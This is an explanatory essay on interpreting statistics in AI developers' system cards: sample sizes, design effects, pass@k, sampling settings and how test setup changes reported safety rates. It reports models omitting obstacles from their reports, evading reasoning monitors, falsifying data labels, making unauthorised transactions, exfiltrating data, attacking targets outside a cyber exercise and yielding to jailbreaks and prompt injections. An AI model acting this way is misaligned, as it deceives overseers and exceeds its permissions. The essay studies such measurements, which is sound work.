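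SpaceXAI states in its Grok 4.6 card that, unless otherwise noted, the results come from the final deployed *checkpoint*, the saved state of the model that users receive. The company also says that it never switches users to a different model without telling them. Together, these statements link the test results directly to the product. Readers still can't tell from them which safeguards were active during a test, because a developer can run the same checkpoint with its filters on or off.

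OpenAI's comparisons are harder to trace. OpenAI advises against comparing new results with scores in older cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. An analyst who wants to follow one behaviour over several releases therefore has to compare models within a single card. Even there, the figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and can differ from the figures OpenAI published at launch.

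System cards also change after publication. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. The same day, it noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests, and it put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. Two people who quote different figures from the card may both be quoting it accurately, so citations should include the version's date.

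Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A high score for Mythos on a hacking test is compatible with a high refusal rate for Fable, because the score is evidence of what the model can do and the refusal rate is evidence of what the public can get it to do. A result labelled only "Claude 5.2" would omit the most important part of the configuration, which is the safeguards.

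Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes elicitation in a separate section, about a page long, before the results on weapons and cybersecurity. Describing it once avoids repetition and works well as long as the developer also notes any test that departs from the description. The report's figures are for Argon and do not automatically apply to the newer Carbon model, which Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) introduced on 28 October as Google's strongest.

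Late changes to a model also make its reported results harder to interpret. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the card, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests after it saw declines in jailbreak resistance. Any jailbreak rate for these models describes them either before or after that adjustment. A regulator would want both rates, measured on the same prompts, to see how much of the decline the adjustment reversed.

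### Summaries and the tests behind them

Many readers never get beyond a card's opening summary, which tends to describe results in words where an analyst needs numbers. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the models meet or exceed the cybersecurity performance of Mythos 5 across its internal tests. It adds that Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" Claude Opus 5 on "almost all" the cyber tests in the card, and names four of them. An analyst also needs to know how many tests there were and which ones were the exceptions, because an exception on a test of real software could be more relevant to a regulator than a large lead on an exercise.

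In the same summary, Anthropic attributes its higher rating of alignment risk to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. An interval around a benchmark score would not have helped anyone foresee those incidents. Better statistics would make the test results easier to judge, but a regulator should also read the incident reports.

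OpenAI's highlights for GPT-6.2, as Mowshowitz relays them, are similar in style. Both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on "most" alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in "some" tests. Mowshowitz reads the card's biology results as a slight decline on the tests for OpenAI's High threshold and a small net gain on those for the more serious Critical threshold. Sample sizes matter most for changes described as slight or small, since chance alone could account for them.

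For biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, the OpenAI card separates the evaluations used to assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments". An analyst with limited time should start with the threshold evaluations, because an error there could change the safeguards that OpenAI applies. Self-improvement is a good place to begin, because OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and that its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol does not. That distinction could be due to chance if Sol fell just short on a small test, but confidence intervals would support it if the gap was wide or the test large.

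OpenAI evidently regards the system card as the place for such detail. In a post before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, it promised to share more about its safety, security and alignment testing in the card. OpenAI kept that promise in general, but the card omits the denominator for the prompt injection results, at least from the text.

### Do exact counts come from outside testers?

The clearest counts in the cards discussed above, 15 of 46 trials and 17 of 33 questions for Claude Opus 4, are in Anthropic's account of its own evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's finding about Mythos 5 appears in Simula's review as a ratio of about seven, without the counts. These examples give little support to the idea that exact counts come mainly from external testers, who have less reason to present a model favourably and whose reputation depends on their methods.

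SecureBio's public summary of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra also describes results mostly in words, such as "rarely" and "every request" for refusals. It refers readers to a full technical report for the benchmark results, methodology and limitations. The summary of Anthropic's 5.1 card describes the findings of METR, another outside tester, only as consistent with the company's own assessment.

The difference seems more likely to be between summaries and full reports, whoever writes them. Four or five examples are too few to be confident about this. The developer also usually chooses which external findings to include and how to word them, so a card may not represent a tester's reporting fairly.

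Outside testers also work under time pressure, which can limit the statistics they produce. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received the updated configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. A tester with a week to examine the version meant for launch may have to choose between trying more items and repeating each item more often. Access dates are therefore worth reporting alongside the sample size, and SecureBio publishes its dates.

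## Working out what was counted

A tester can add runs by writing new items or by repeating existing ones, but the two can reduce uncertainty by very different amounts. For every rate, an analyst therefore needs to know how many different items the test contained and how many times the model attempted each one. Cards often omit one or both numbers, though a reader can sometimes work out part of what is missing.

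### Prompts and responses in the Claude 2 card

Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2 reports four flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses to each prompt, which is almost enough information to work out what was counted. Kaur's 95% interval for the rate per prompt was 0.33% to 3.09%.

That interval estimates the share of prompts of this kind on which Claude 2 would give at least one such response in five tries. It allows for chance in both the choice of prompts and the five responses. It applies only to five tries, because Anthropic would probably have flagged fewer than four prompts with one response per prompt, and more than four with fifty.

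The rate per response is harder to determine, because the four prompts could have produced anything from 4 to 20 harmful responses. Anthropic's remark that one of the prompts disrupted the model about half the time narrows the range slightly. If that means two or three of the prompt's five responses were harmful, and the other three prompts had between one and five harmful responses each, the total was 5 to 18, or 0.30% to 1.1% of the 1,640 responses. The highest of these rates is more than three times the lowest, even before allowing for chance.

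Dividing 4 by 1,640 gives only the lowest possible rate per response in this sample, because 4 is a number of prompts and 1,640 is a number of responses. The result, 0.24% with an exact interval of about 0.07% to 0.62%, can mislead because it looks both safer and more precise than the rate per prompt.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the normal approximation are usually far too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Claude 2's test had 328 prompts, but the approximation is still poor because there were only four events. It would give an interval from 0.03% to 2.4%. The upper end, which matters most to a regulator, is about 0.7 percentage points too low.

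### More items or more runs

Suppose a test has n items and the model attempts each of them m times. Each item has its own probability of success, p, which might be 0.9 for an easy item and 0.2 for a hard one.

For a single item, the average of m runs varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/m. Let W be the average of p(1 − p) over all items, so that W/m is the average variance *within* an item. The success probabilities also differ from item to item, and B is the variance *between* them. The two variances add, and averaging over n independent items divides the total by n. The standard error of the overall score is therefore:

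SE = √( (B + W/m) / n )

Miller gives an equivalent formula, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives it step by step for AI agents.

When the model attempts each item once, m is 1 and the numerator is B + W. For pass-or-fail items with an overall success rate P, that sum is always P(1 − P), however it divides between B and W, so the formula reduces to the ordinary one for a rate. With repeated runs, the division between B and W matters a great deal.

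The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for three cases in which a model averages 50% on a test of 33 items, the size of the Deloitte biology test. At one extreme, the model has a 50% chance of passing each item, so B is zero and W is 0.25. At the other, it always passes half the items and always fails the other half, so B is 0.25 and W is zero. Miller's illustration lies in between, with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6.

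| Runs per item | Every item a coin flip | Probabilities spread evenly | Half always pass, half always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

The first row is the same in all three columns. One run over many independent items therefore supports a valid interval for the average score, and running each item only once is not in itself a reason to dismiss a result. But a single run cannot show which column the test belongs to, so it doesn't measure how reliably the model passes any one item, which can matter more than the average. For example, a model that refuses half of a set of harmful requests might refuse each one with 50% probability, or it might always refuse the same half. A user who gets a refusal can get around it by asking again only in the first case.

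For a fixed number of runs, new items are at least as good as repeats. With 330 runs, a tester could use 330 items once each and get a standard error of 2.8 points in every column, or use 33 items ten times each and get a standard error from 2.8 to 8.7 points, depending on the column. Repeats make sense when items are expensive to make, such as when specialists have to write the questions or engineers have to build a simulated office. Miller advises adding runs until W/m is much smaller than B, after which further runs barely change the standard error.

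Miller also warns against lowering the temperature just to make scores less noisy. If the success probabilities on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model at temperature zero would in theory always give its more likely answer, so it would always pass half the questions and always fail the rest. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. This moves the test from the middle column of the table to the last one, where more runs don't help.

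The 8.7 points in the last column measure how far the score might have differed with another 33 items of the same kind. Running the same 33 items again would give exactly the same score. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish between estimating performance on this benchmark and estimating it on the wider population of tasks. For the benchmark, the standard error is √( W/(nm) ), which the tester can make as small as they like by adding runs. For the wider population, B remains in the standard error however many runs are added. A regulator nearly always wants the second estimate, since nobody expects attackers to limit themselves to the prompts in the test.

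Their numerical example has 20 simulated tasks with 20 runs each and an average score of 48%. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Grouping the runs by task gives 7.3 points, or a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. For those 20 tasks alone, the right figure is the run-to-run component, 2.0 points. The 2.5-point figure is therefore wrong both for those tasks and for the wider population of tasks.

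### The design effect

Survey statisticians express the same idea as a *design effect*, the factor by which related results inflate the variance of an estimate. Kaur uses the standard formula, in which m is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The *effective sample size* is the total number of results divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent results that would carry the same information. When the groups are repeated runs of one item, ρ is B/(B + W), which is 0 for the coin flips, 1 for the items with fixed outcomes and 1/3 for the evenly spread ones. Ten runs of each of 33 evenly spread items have a design effect of 4, so the 330 runs carry as much information as about 83 independent ones. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) calls ρ the intraclass correlation and recommends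 averaging the runs of each task before estimating the variance, which avoids the pooling mistake.

For Claude 2, m is 5 and ρ is unknown, so the effective size of the 1,640 responses could be anywhere from 328, if the five responses to a prompt always agreed, to 1,640, if they were unrelated. If ρ were 0.5, it would be about 550. The remark about the half-disrupted prompt shows that responses to one prompt did not always agree, but it is not enough to estimate ρ.

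Different prompts can also be related. Developers often produce them from a few templates or by paraphrasing, and a model that resists one paraphrase tends to resist the next. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Kaur calculates that 25 prompts per group with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so a test of 1,000 prompts would provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. Kaur also advises against putting an effective sample size into an exact interval formula, because the formula assumes a whole number of independent trials. It is better to use a statistical model that represents the grouping directly.

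The effect varied widely across the public benchmarks Miller measured. Accounting for groups of related questions raised the standard error on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, by a factor of about 3. The design effect is the square of that factor, roughly 9, so DROP provides about as much information as 1,000 unrelated questions. The design effect was about 3.5 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.2 on the reading test RACE-H.

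Long agent sessions raise the same question, because each contains many graded steps. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests data analysis in 68 tasks with 2,225 turns in total, where later turns depend on earlier results. The best model scored 48%. The standard error would be about 1 point if the turns were independent, and about 6 points if the model got each task either entirely right or entirely wrong. Xu and colleagues found that errors cascade from turn to turn, so 1 point is certainly too small. They average within each task before averaging across tasks, so 68 is the sensible sample size to quote.

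Counting runs instead of tasks makes a noticeable difference when there are very few tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led another by 0.054 after a single run. Its score was 0.300 higher on one task, which added 0.060 to the average difference, so the other four tasks together slightly favoured the rival. Even after three runs per configuration, the analysis still used five observations, one per task, rather than fifteen. With five observations, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96.

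### What a "±" can mean

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. They report 31.4% ± 1.0% for the model DeepSWE-preview. The 1.0 is the standard deviation of the ten scores, or roughly how far a single pass through the benchmark typically fell from the average.

Several other figures could follow the same sign, and a reader can estimate them from the ones given. A standard deviation of 1.0 point across runs of 500 tasks implies that W is about 0.01² × 500, or 0.05. The total variance is 0.314 × 0.686, or about 0.215, so B is about 0.165.

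| What the "±" could report | Size in points |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ten single-pass scores | 1.0 |
| Standard error of the ten-pass average, for these 500 tasks only | 0.3 |
| Standard error of the ten-pass average, for tasks of this kind in general | 1.8 |
| 95% margin for tasks of this kind in general | 3.6 |

The largest of these is more than ten times the smallest, and all four are valid descriptions of the same data. Milletarì and Kundu, by contrast, print a standard error after the ± sign. Their result of 0.534 ± 0.033 on 104 booking tasks therefore has a 95% interval of about ±6.5 percentage points. An analyst who assumed that both papers used the same definition would misread one of them.

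To avoid this confusion, the author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) requires papers to state which source of variation their error bars capture, and recommends saying whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. *ORAgentBench* (2026) states that its error bars show the standard deviation of three runs, and that three are too few for the bars to serve as confidence intervals. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about half to six times the value calculated from three runs.

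Readers can roughly check an unexplained "±" in a card by comparing it with √( P(1 − P)/n ), where P is the score and n is the number of items. For a score of 31% on 500 tasks, that is 2.1 points. If the card's figure is much smaller, it probably describes variation between runs and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The check can mislead if the developer ran each item many times and the outcomes were close to coin flips, because the true standard error would then also be small.

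### Run-to-run variation in recent tests

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts from three models, each run with two kinds of scaffolding at two temperatures. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, because the computing systems that run the models are not perfectly repeatable. The researchers conclude that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points from single passes may be noise.

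To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² passes, where s is the standard deviation between passes. If s is 1.5 points, that is 9 passes for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference. These numbers apply only to a difference on the same 500 tasks, and the better agent on those tasks may not do better on new ones.

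Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V³AST-Bench*, built 212 software tasks in which a coding agent can cause harm, such as leaking credentials or deleting data, and used programs to check whether the harm occurred. They ran each combination of model, scaffolding and task four times. They scored only the tasks where the agent also completed a harmless version of the same work every time, so that incompetence would not count as safety.

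On average, 46.0% of single runs caused harm, while 55.0% of the combinations had harm in at least one of the four runs. "The agent caused harm on 46% of tasks" and "on 55% of tasks" could therefore describe the same experiment, depending on whether harm is counted in a single run or in any of four.

Feng and colleagues scored Claude Opus 4.8 on 769 combinations of task and scaffolding, and most gave the same outcome in all four runs. The model caused harm in none of the runs for 574 combinations, in all four for 103, and in some but not all for 92. Averaging k(4 − k)/12 over all the combinations, where k is the number of harmful runs out of four, gives an estimate of about 0.033 for W. The total variance is about 0.155, so luck between runs accounts for about a fifth of it, and ρ is about 0.79. Running everything four times therefore reduced the standard error of the average by only about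 8% compared with a single run.

Even that calculation understates the uncertainty, because it treats the 769 combinations as independent when they come from at most 212 tasks, each tried with up to four kinds of scaffolding. The standard deviation between the four repetitions was 0.64 points for this model, and between 0.4 and 1.2 points across all eleven models. Feng and colleagues warn that these figures are not confidence intervals. The repetitions all used the same tasks, so their close agreement is little evidence of how the model would do on other tasks.

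The repeats were still worthwhile, because they identified the 92 combinations with mixed results. A single run would have classed each of those as either safe or harmful. But four runs can still miss harmful behavior, since an agent that causes harm in 20% of its attempts at a task has a 41% chance of causing none in four runs.

Other agent tests show more variation between runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) covers 432 combinations with five runs each. Run-to-run noise made up about 54% of the variance in scores, and the intervals for individual combinations remained wide. The comparable share was about 21% for Claude Opus 4.8, and the DeepSWE-preview figures above imply about 23%. The comparison is rough because these studies divide the variance somewhat differently. But the shares vary too much for an analyst to assume a typical value, and a developer that has repeated its runs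 can easily publish its own.

Averages can also hide erratic behaviour on individual tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports an expense-claim task on which Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Claude Opus's best score was also 0.80, so a card that reported only each model's best run would have made the two look equally good. Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs, which suggests that it failed in the same way each time.

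### The workplace table in the GPT-6 Astra card

The table of rates in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is an example of how much a reader can work out without the denominators. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office applications, including email, web browsing and sales software. The tasks were deliberately adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a "confirmation policy", an instruction that specifies when the model must ask the user before acting and that is on by default for users. The table below gives the rates of misaligned outcomes for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's table also covers two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra.

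| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
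| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

OpenAI does not give the number of tasks, the number of runs or any intervals in that part of the card. The rows must have different denominators. Without the policy, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases, but its overall rate of misaligned outcomes was 18.8%. Every run with an unauthorised transaction also counts as a run with a misaligned outcome, so if both rates used the same runs, the overall rate would be at least 38.0%. Presumably OpenAI calculated each rate over the tasks in which that outcome could occur, in which case every row has its own unknown sample size.

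Rounding puts a lower limit on those sizes, as it did for the prompt injection scores, and it works best on small rates. Sol's 0.2% for circumventing restrictions stands for a value between 0.15% and 0.25%. The rate isn't zero, so there was at least one failure. One failure in 400 runs is exactly 0.25%, so there must have been more than 400 runs. In general, if r is the reported rate and h is half a unit in its last decimal place, then:

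n > 1/(r + h)

A second rate in the same row can tighten the limit. With the policy on, Terra's rate for circumventing restrictions was 0.4%. If Terra and Sol had the same number of runs, the smallest number that produces both percentages is 445, with two failures for Terra and one for Sol. For service disruption, the non-zero rates across the four models and two setups are 0.3%, 0.6%, 0.8% and 1.0%. If these all come from the same number of runs, that number is at least 616. But the numbers could easily differ, because runs crash or testers exclude them. In a different test in the same card, the UK's AI Security Institute reports one result out of 500 samples and the comparison out of 499. If the numbers do differ, the 0.3% implies only that there were at least 286 runs.

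These are minimum numbers of runs, and the rounded rates set no upper limit. Four failures in 2,000 runs also give 0.2%. The method is weakest for high rates, which are often the most worrying. Sol's 38.0% for unauthorised transactions could come from 19 failures in 50 runs, which would give an interval of 26% to 52%. A reported 0.0% gives no lower limit on the number of runs, since any test without a failure would produce it.

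Readers also can't tell from the rounding whether the units are tasks or runs. Five hundred runs might be 500 tasks attempted once each or 50 tasks attempted ten times each. If outcomes on repeated attempts at the same task were as consistent as in Feng and colleagues' tests of Claude Opus 4.8, the 500 runs on 50 tasks would be only as informative as about 60 independent runs.

The missing numbers affect how far readers can rely on OpenAI's comments on the table. OpenAI says that showing the models the policy reduced the overall rate further. Sol's rate had a large fall, from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. If the runs were independent, OpenAI would have needed about 15,000 in each setup for a fall the size of Astra's to be statistically significant, though running the same tasks in both setups would reduce that number. Astra's rate of data exfiltration was slightly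 higher with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%), which is probably noise as well.

OpenAI gives full counts elsewhere in the card, so the omission isn't a general policy. To estimate misbehaviour in its own coding work, it took 54,218 past tasks from its staff and had each model write a new final turn once for each task. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment and Sol received 73. Astra's rate is 0.063%, with a Wilson interval of 0.045% to 0.088%. Tasks from the same project may resemble each other, which would widen the interval somewhat, but the sample covers a broad range of real work.

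Apollo Research, an outside tester, did the opposite and ran one simulated research task 10,000 times. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of those runs. The interval, 0.11% to 0.27%, is a precise estimate of how often Astra does this in that task. But with a single task, n is 1 and B cannot be estimated, so the 10,000 runs don't measure how much the rate would change in a different task.

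## Identifying the sampling settings and the number of attempts

Two testers can run a model the same number of times on the same items and still report different rates because they configured it differently. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first listed a score of 5.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of writing software exploits. A later version of the page listed 11.5%. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI then considered going back to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy for Sol. Both figures may be accurate for the settings used, but a confidence interval around either would not have shown which settings those were.

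### Settings for a single attempt

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model starts its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 80% of the time and with compliance 20% of the time, and that the rest of the answer always follows from the start. At a temperature of 0.5, the model complies 5.9% of the time. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the more likely start, so it never complies. If compliance were the more likely start, lowering the temperature would make the model comply more often, so the direction of the effect depends on the model and the request. Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0 in popular software for running the same science benchmark.

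Higher reasoning effort usually raises scores on tests of ability, but its effect on behaviour is harder to predict. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort level and 50.6% at the highest, Apollo Research found signs in Astra's written reasoning that it suspected it was being tested. A misbehaviour rate measured at maximum effort therefore comes from a model that more often suspects a test.

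OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, notes that its scores "are the maximum at any effort". Reporting the maximum is the cautious choice for a dangerous ability, though it inflates the score slightly. If a model's true score is the same at five effort levels, and chance moves each measured score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of the five will be about 1.7 points too high on average. The post also has a table of failure rates, where lower is better, so the note could mean either the worst rate or the best one.

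The token budget limits how much a model can write, and so how long it can work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) of simulated network attacks, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

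The token budget can also decide which of two models scores higher. GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, beats GPT-5.6 Sol on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym when both use similar numbers of tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol can make use of far more tokens, and its best score is 30.3%, against 22.1% for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's results could therefore defensibly be summarized as showing that either model is the more capable one.

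Scaffolding, which OpenAI calls a *harness*, can matter more than any of these. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffolding alone changed scores on a coding benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The largest recent example is from ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle environments. When its makers ran Astra with each scaffolding, the model scored 62.7% with theirs and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI says its version changes two settings to match real use better and does not target the test.

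Attackers can build scaffolding too. When AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity queries OpenAI had supplied. They used a coding agent to write software that reapplied the jailbreak at every turn. As OpenAI acknowledges, a safeguard test without such tools measures resistance to less determined attackers.

### Turning several attempts into one score

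Many cards report *pass@k*, the chance of at least one success in k attempts at the same item. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then for that item:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score for the whole test is the average over items. Applying the formula to the average success rate instead can give a badly wrong answer. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the challenges in a single attempt. If every challenge had been equally hard, four attempts would have raised that to 96.2%. It actually rose to 68.7%, because Sol kept failing the same challenges. Astra's score rose from 88.0% with one attempt to 99.2% with four. Astra's failure rate was therefore about a quarter of Sol's after one attempt and about a fortieth after four, so the reported reduction in failures depends heavily on k.

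Testers who run an item more than k times can use all the runs. With n runs and c successes, the estimate is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 3 successes in 30 runs, pass@1 is 10% and pass@15 is 89%.

In 2025 the developers used different values of k. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic reported pass@30 on hacking challenges and OpenAI pass@12, while Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned no such method. If a model solves a challenge in 5% of attempts, its pass@12 is 46% and its pass@30 is 79%. A reader comparing the two companies' scores could therefore have mistaken the effect of more attempts for greater ability.

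*Best-of-k* applies the same idea to graded answers by keeping the highest grade, as Anthropic did with its creative biology questions. The public version of ExploitBench uses a more generous rule. Each vulnerability has 16 milestones, and the score counts every milestone that the model reached in any of five attempts. A model that reaches four milestones in one attempt and four different ones in another gets 50%, although neither attempt alone got beyond 25%. Reaching the final milestone, running arbitrary code, earns full marks. OpenAI explains this rule in the card. Without that explanation, readers could easily misread the percentages.

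How realistic pass@k is depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once when an exploit works, so repeated attempts are a fair model of the threat, and pass@1 probably understates the danger from a persistent attacker. In biology, someone with 30 different laboratory protocols, one of them correct, may be unable to tell which, so a high pass@k may overstate the danger.

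*Consensus* scoring avoids that problem by taking the model's most common answer. OpenAI writes cons@32 for the most common of 32 answers. On a question with two options that the model gets right 60% of the time, the consensus is right about 87% of the time, if a coin flip settles ties. On a question it gets right 40% of the time, the consensus is right only about 13% of the time. Consensus therefore raises the model's score on questions it usually gets right and lowers it on questions it usually gets wrong.

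In OpenAI's card, GPT-6 Sol scored just below OpenAI's threshold on a biology test of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. The threshold is 80%, or 48 correct answers, and the model scored 79.2% on cons@32, or 47.5 correct answers. The half may come from a tie or from averaging two sets of results. OpenAI treats the model as highly capable in biology anyway, so the shortfall didn't change its classification, but a pass@1 score could easily have been further from the threshold.

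Refusals complicate the same test. Astra scored 38 of 60 (63.33%). OpenAI also gives an adjusted score of 54 of 60 (90.00%) that counts refusals and evasive answers as correct, which implies 16 such answers. SecureBio corrects for refusals by leaving those questions out, which would give 38 of 44 (86%). Astra's raw score is below the threshold, but both corrected scores are above it. OpenAI uses the adjusted score, which is the cautious choice for assessing what the model knows.

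### The Gray Swan prompt injection test

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents. It tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,810 selected indirect prompt injections from its 2026 competitions. OpenAI reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

Readers may take 8.5% for the chance that a single attack works. That chance could be much lower. If all scenarios are equally weak and attempts are independent, the single-attempt rate p satisfies:

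1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.085

p = 1 − 0.915^(1/15) = 0.0059, or about 0.6%

At the other extreme, Astra always fails in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest. The first attempt then succeeds as often as fifteen do, so the single-attempt average is also 8.5%. If attempts are independent, the average must lie between these two extremes. When the chance of success varies across scenarios, repeated attempts add less, so a higher single-attempt average is needed to reach 8.5% in fifteen attempts. That average cannot exceed 8.5%, because one attempt cannot succeed more often than fifteen.

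The table adds an intermediate case and extends all three to 100 attempts.

| Assumption about the scenarios | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally weak | 0.6% | 8.5% | 45% |
| One in ten is weak, the others never fail | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10% |
| 8.5% always fail, the others never do | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

These cases call for different responses, because in the last one OpenAI could fix a few specific weaknesses, while in the first an attacker who keeps trying will get through almost anywhere. Gray Swan notes that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, so even a 0.5% success rate gives attackers regular opportunities.

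For Sol, the same calculation gives a single-attempt average between 2.1% and 27.0%. The two ranges overlap, so we can't conclude from the 15-attempt figures alone that Astra does better on the first attempt, though it would be surprising if it did not. OpenAI's chart also plots the rates for one and ten attempts, and an analyst should check these before quoting the 8.5%.

OpenAI's description omits the number of scenarios, which is the sample size that matters for this average, and whether the 15 attempts repeat one attack or use different ones. The attacks also predate Astra. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which worked with Gray Swan on an earlier competition, found that attacks developed against robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. If that finding applies here, attacks developed against older, weaker models will understate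 how well new attacks could work against Astra.

### When the setup matters more than the sample

AISI tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises that were hard to solve and seemed to have internet access left on by accident. In some runs the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. Other language models simulated all the responses, so no real system was at risk.

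OpenAI reports the result under two versions of the instructions. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly.

| Instructions | Out-of-scope samples | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access not mentioned | 60 of 499 | 12.0% | 9.5% to 15.2% |
| Internet access excluded more explicitly | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.4% |

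The change in wording cut the rate by a factor of 30, or 11.6 points, while the sampling error on the larger rate is about ±3 points. Some samples may share a scenario, which would widen both intervals, but even with a design effect of 4 the intervals would not overlap. An analyst who had seen only one row would have had a precise estimate without knowing how little it applied to the other set of instructions. To forecast real use, the analyst needs to know how operators usually write their instructions, and the test provides no evidence on that.

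Neither row shows how earlier models behaved. In a summary of its post on the test, AISI says that Astra carried out such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's account of the findings omits this comparison.

Safeguards can change how models compare as well as their individual failure rates. On OpenAI's internal test of safety in computer use, Sol's failure rate was 22.0% and Astra's was 2.4%, a ratio of about nine. With Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%, a ratio of a little over two. A buyer who uses Auto-review would therefore gain much less by switching from Sol to Astra than a buyer who doesn't.

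The answer format had a similar effect in the 2025 virology comparison, where o3 tied with o1 when the models had to pick one correct option but led by nine points when they had to select every correct option. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time in the first format and about 6% of the time in the second, which has 16 possible combinations. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have been close to the highest it could register, which would have hidden o3's improvement.

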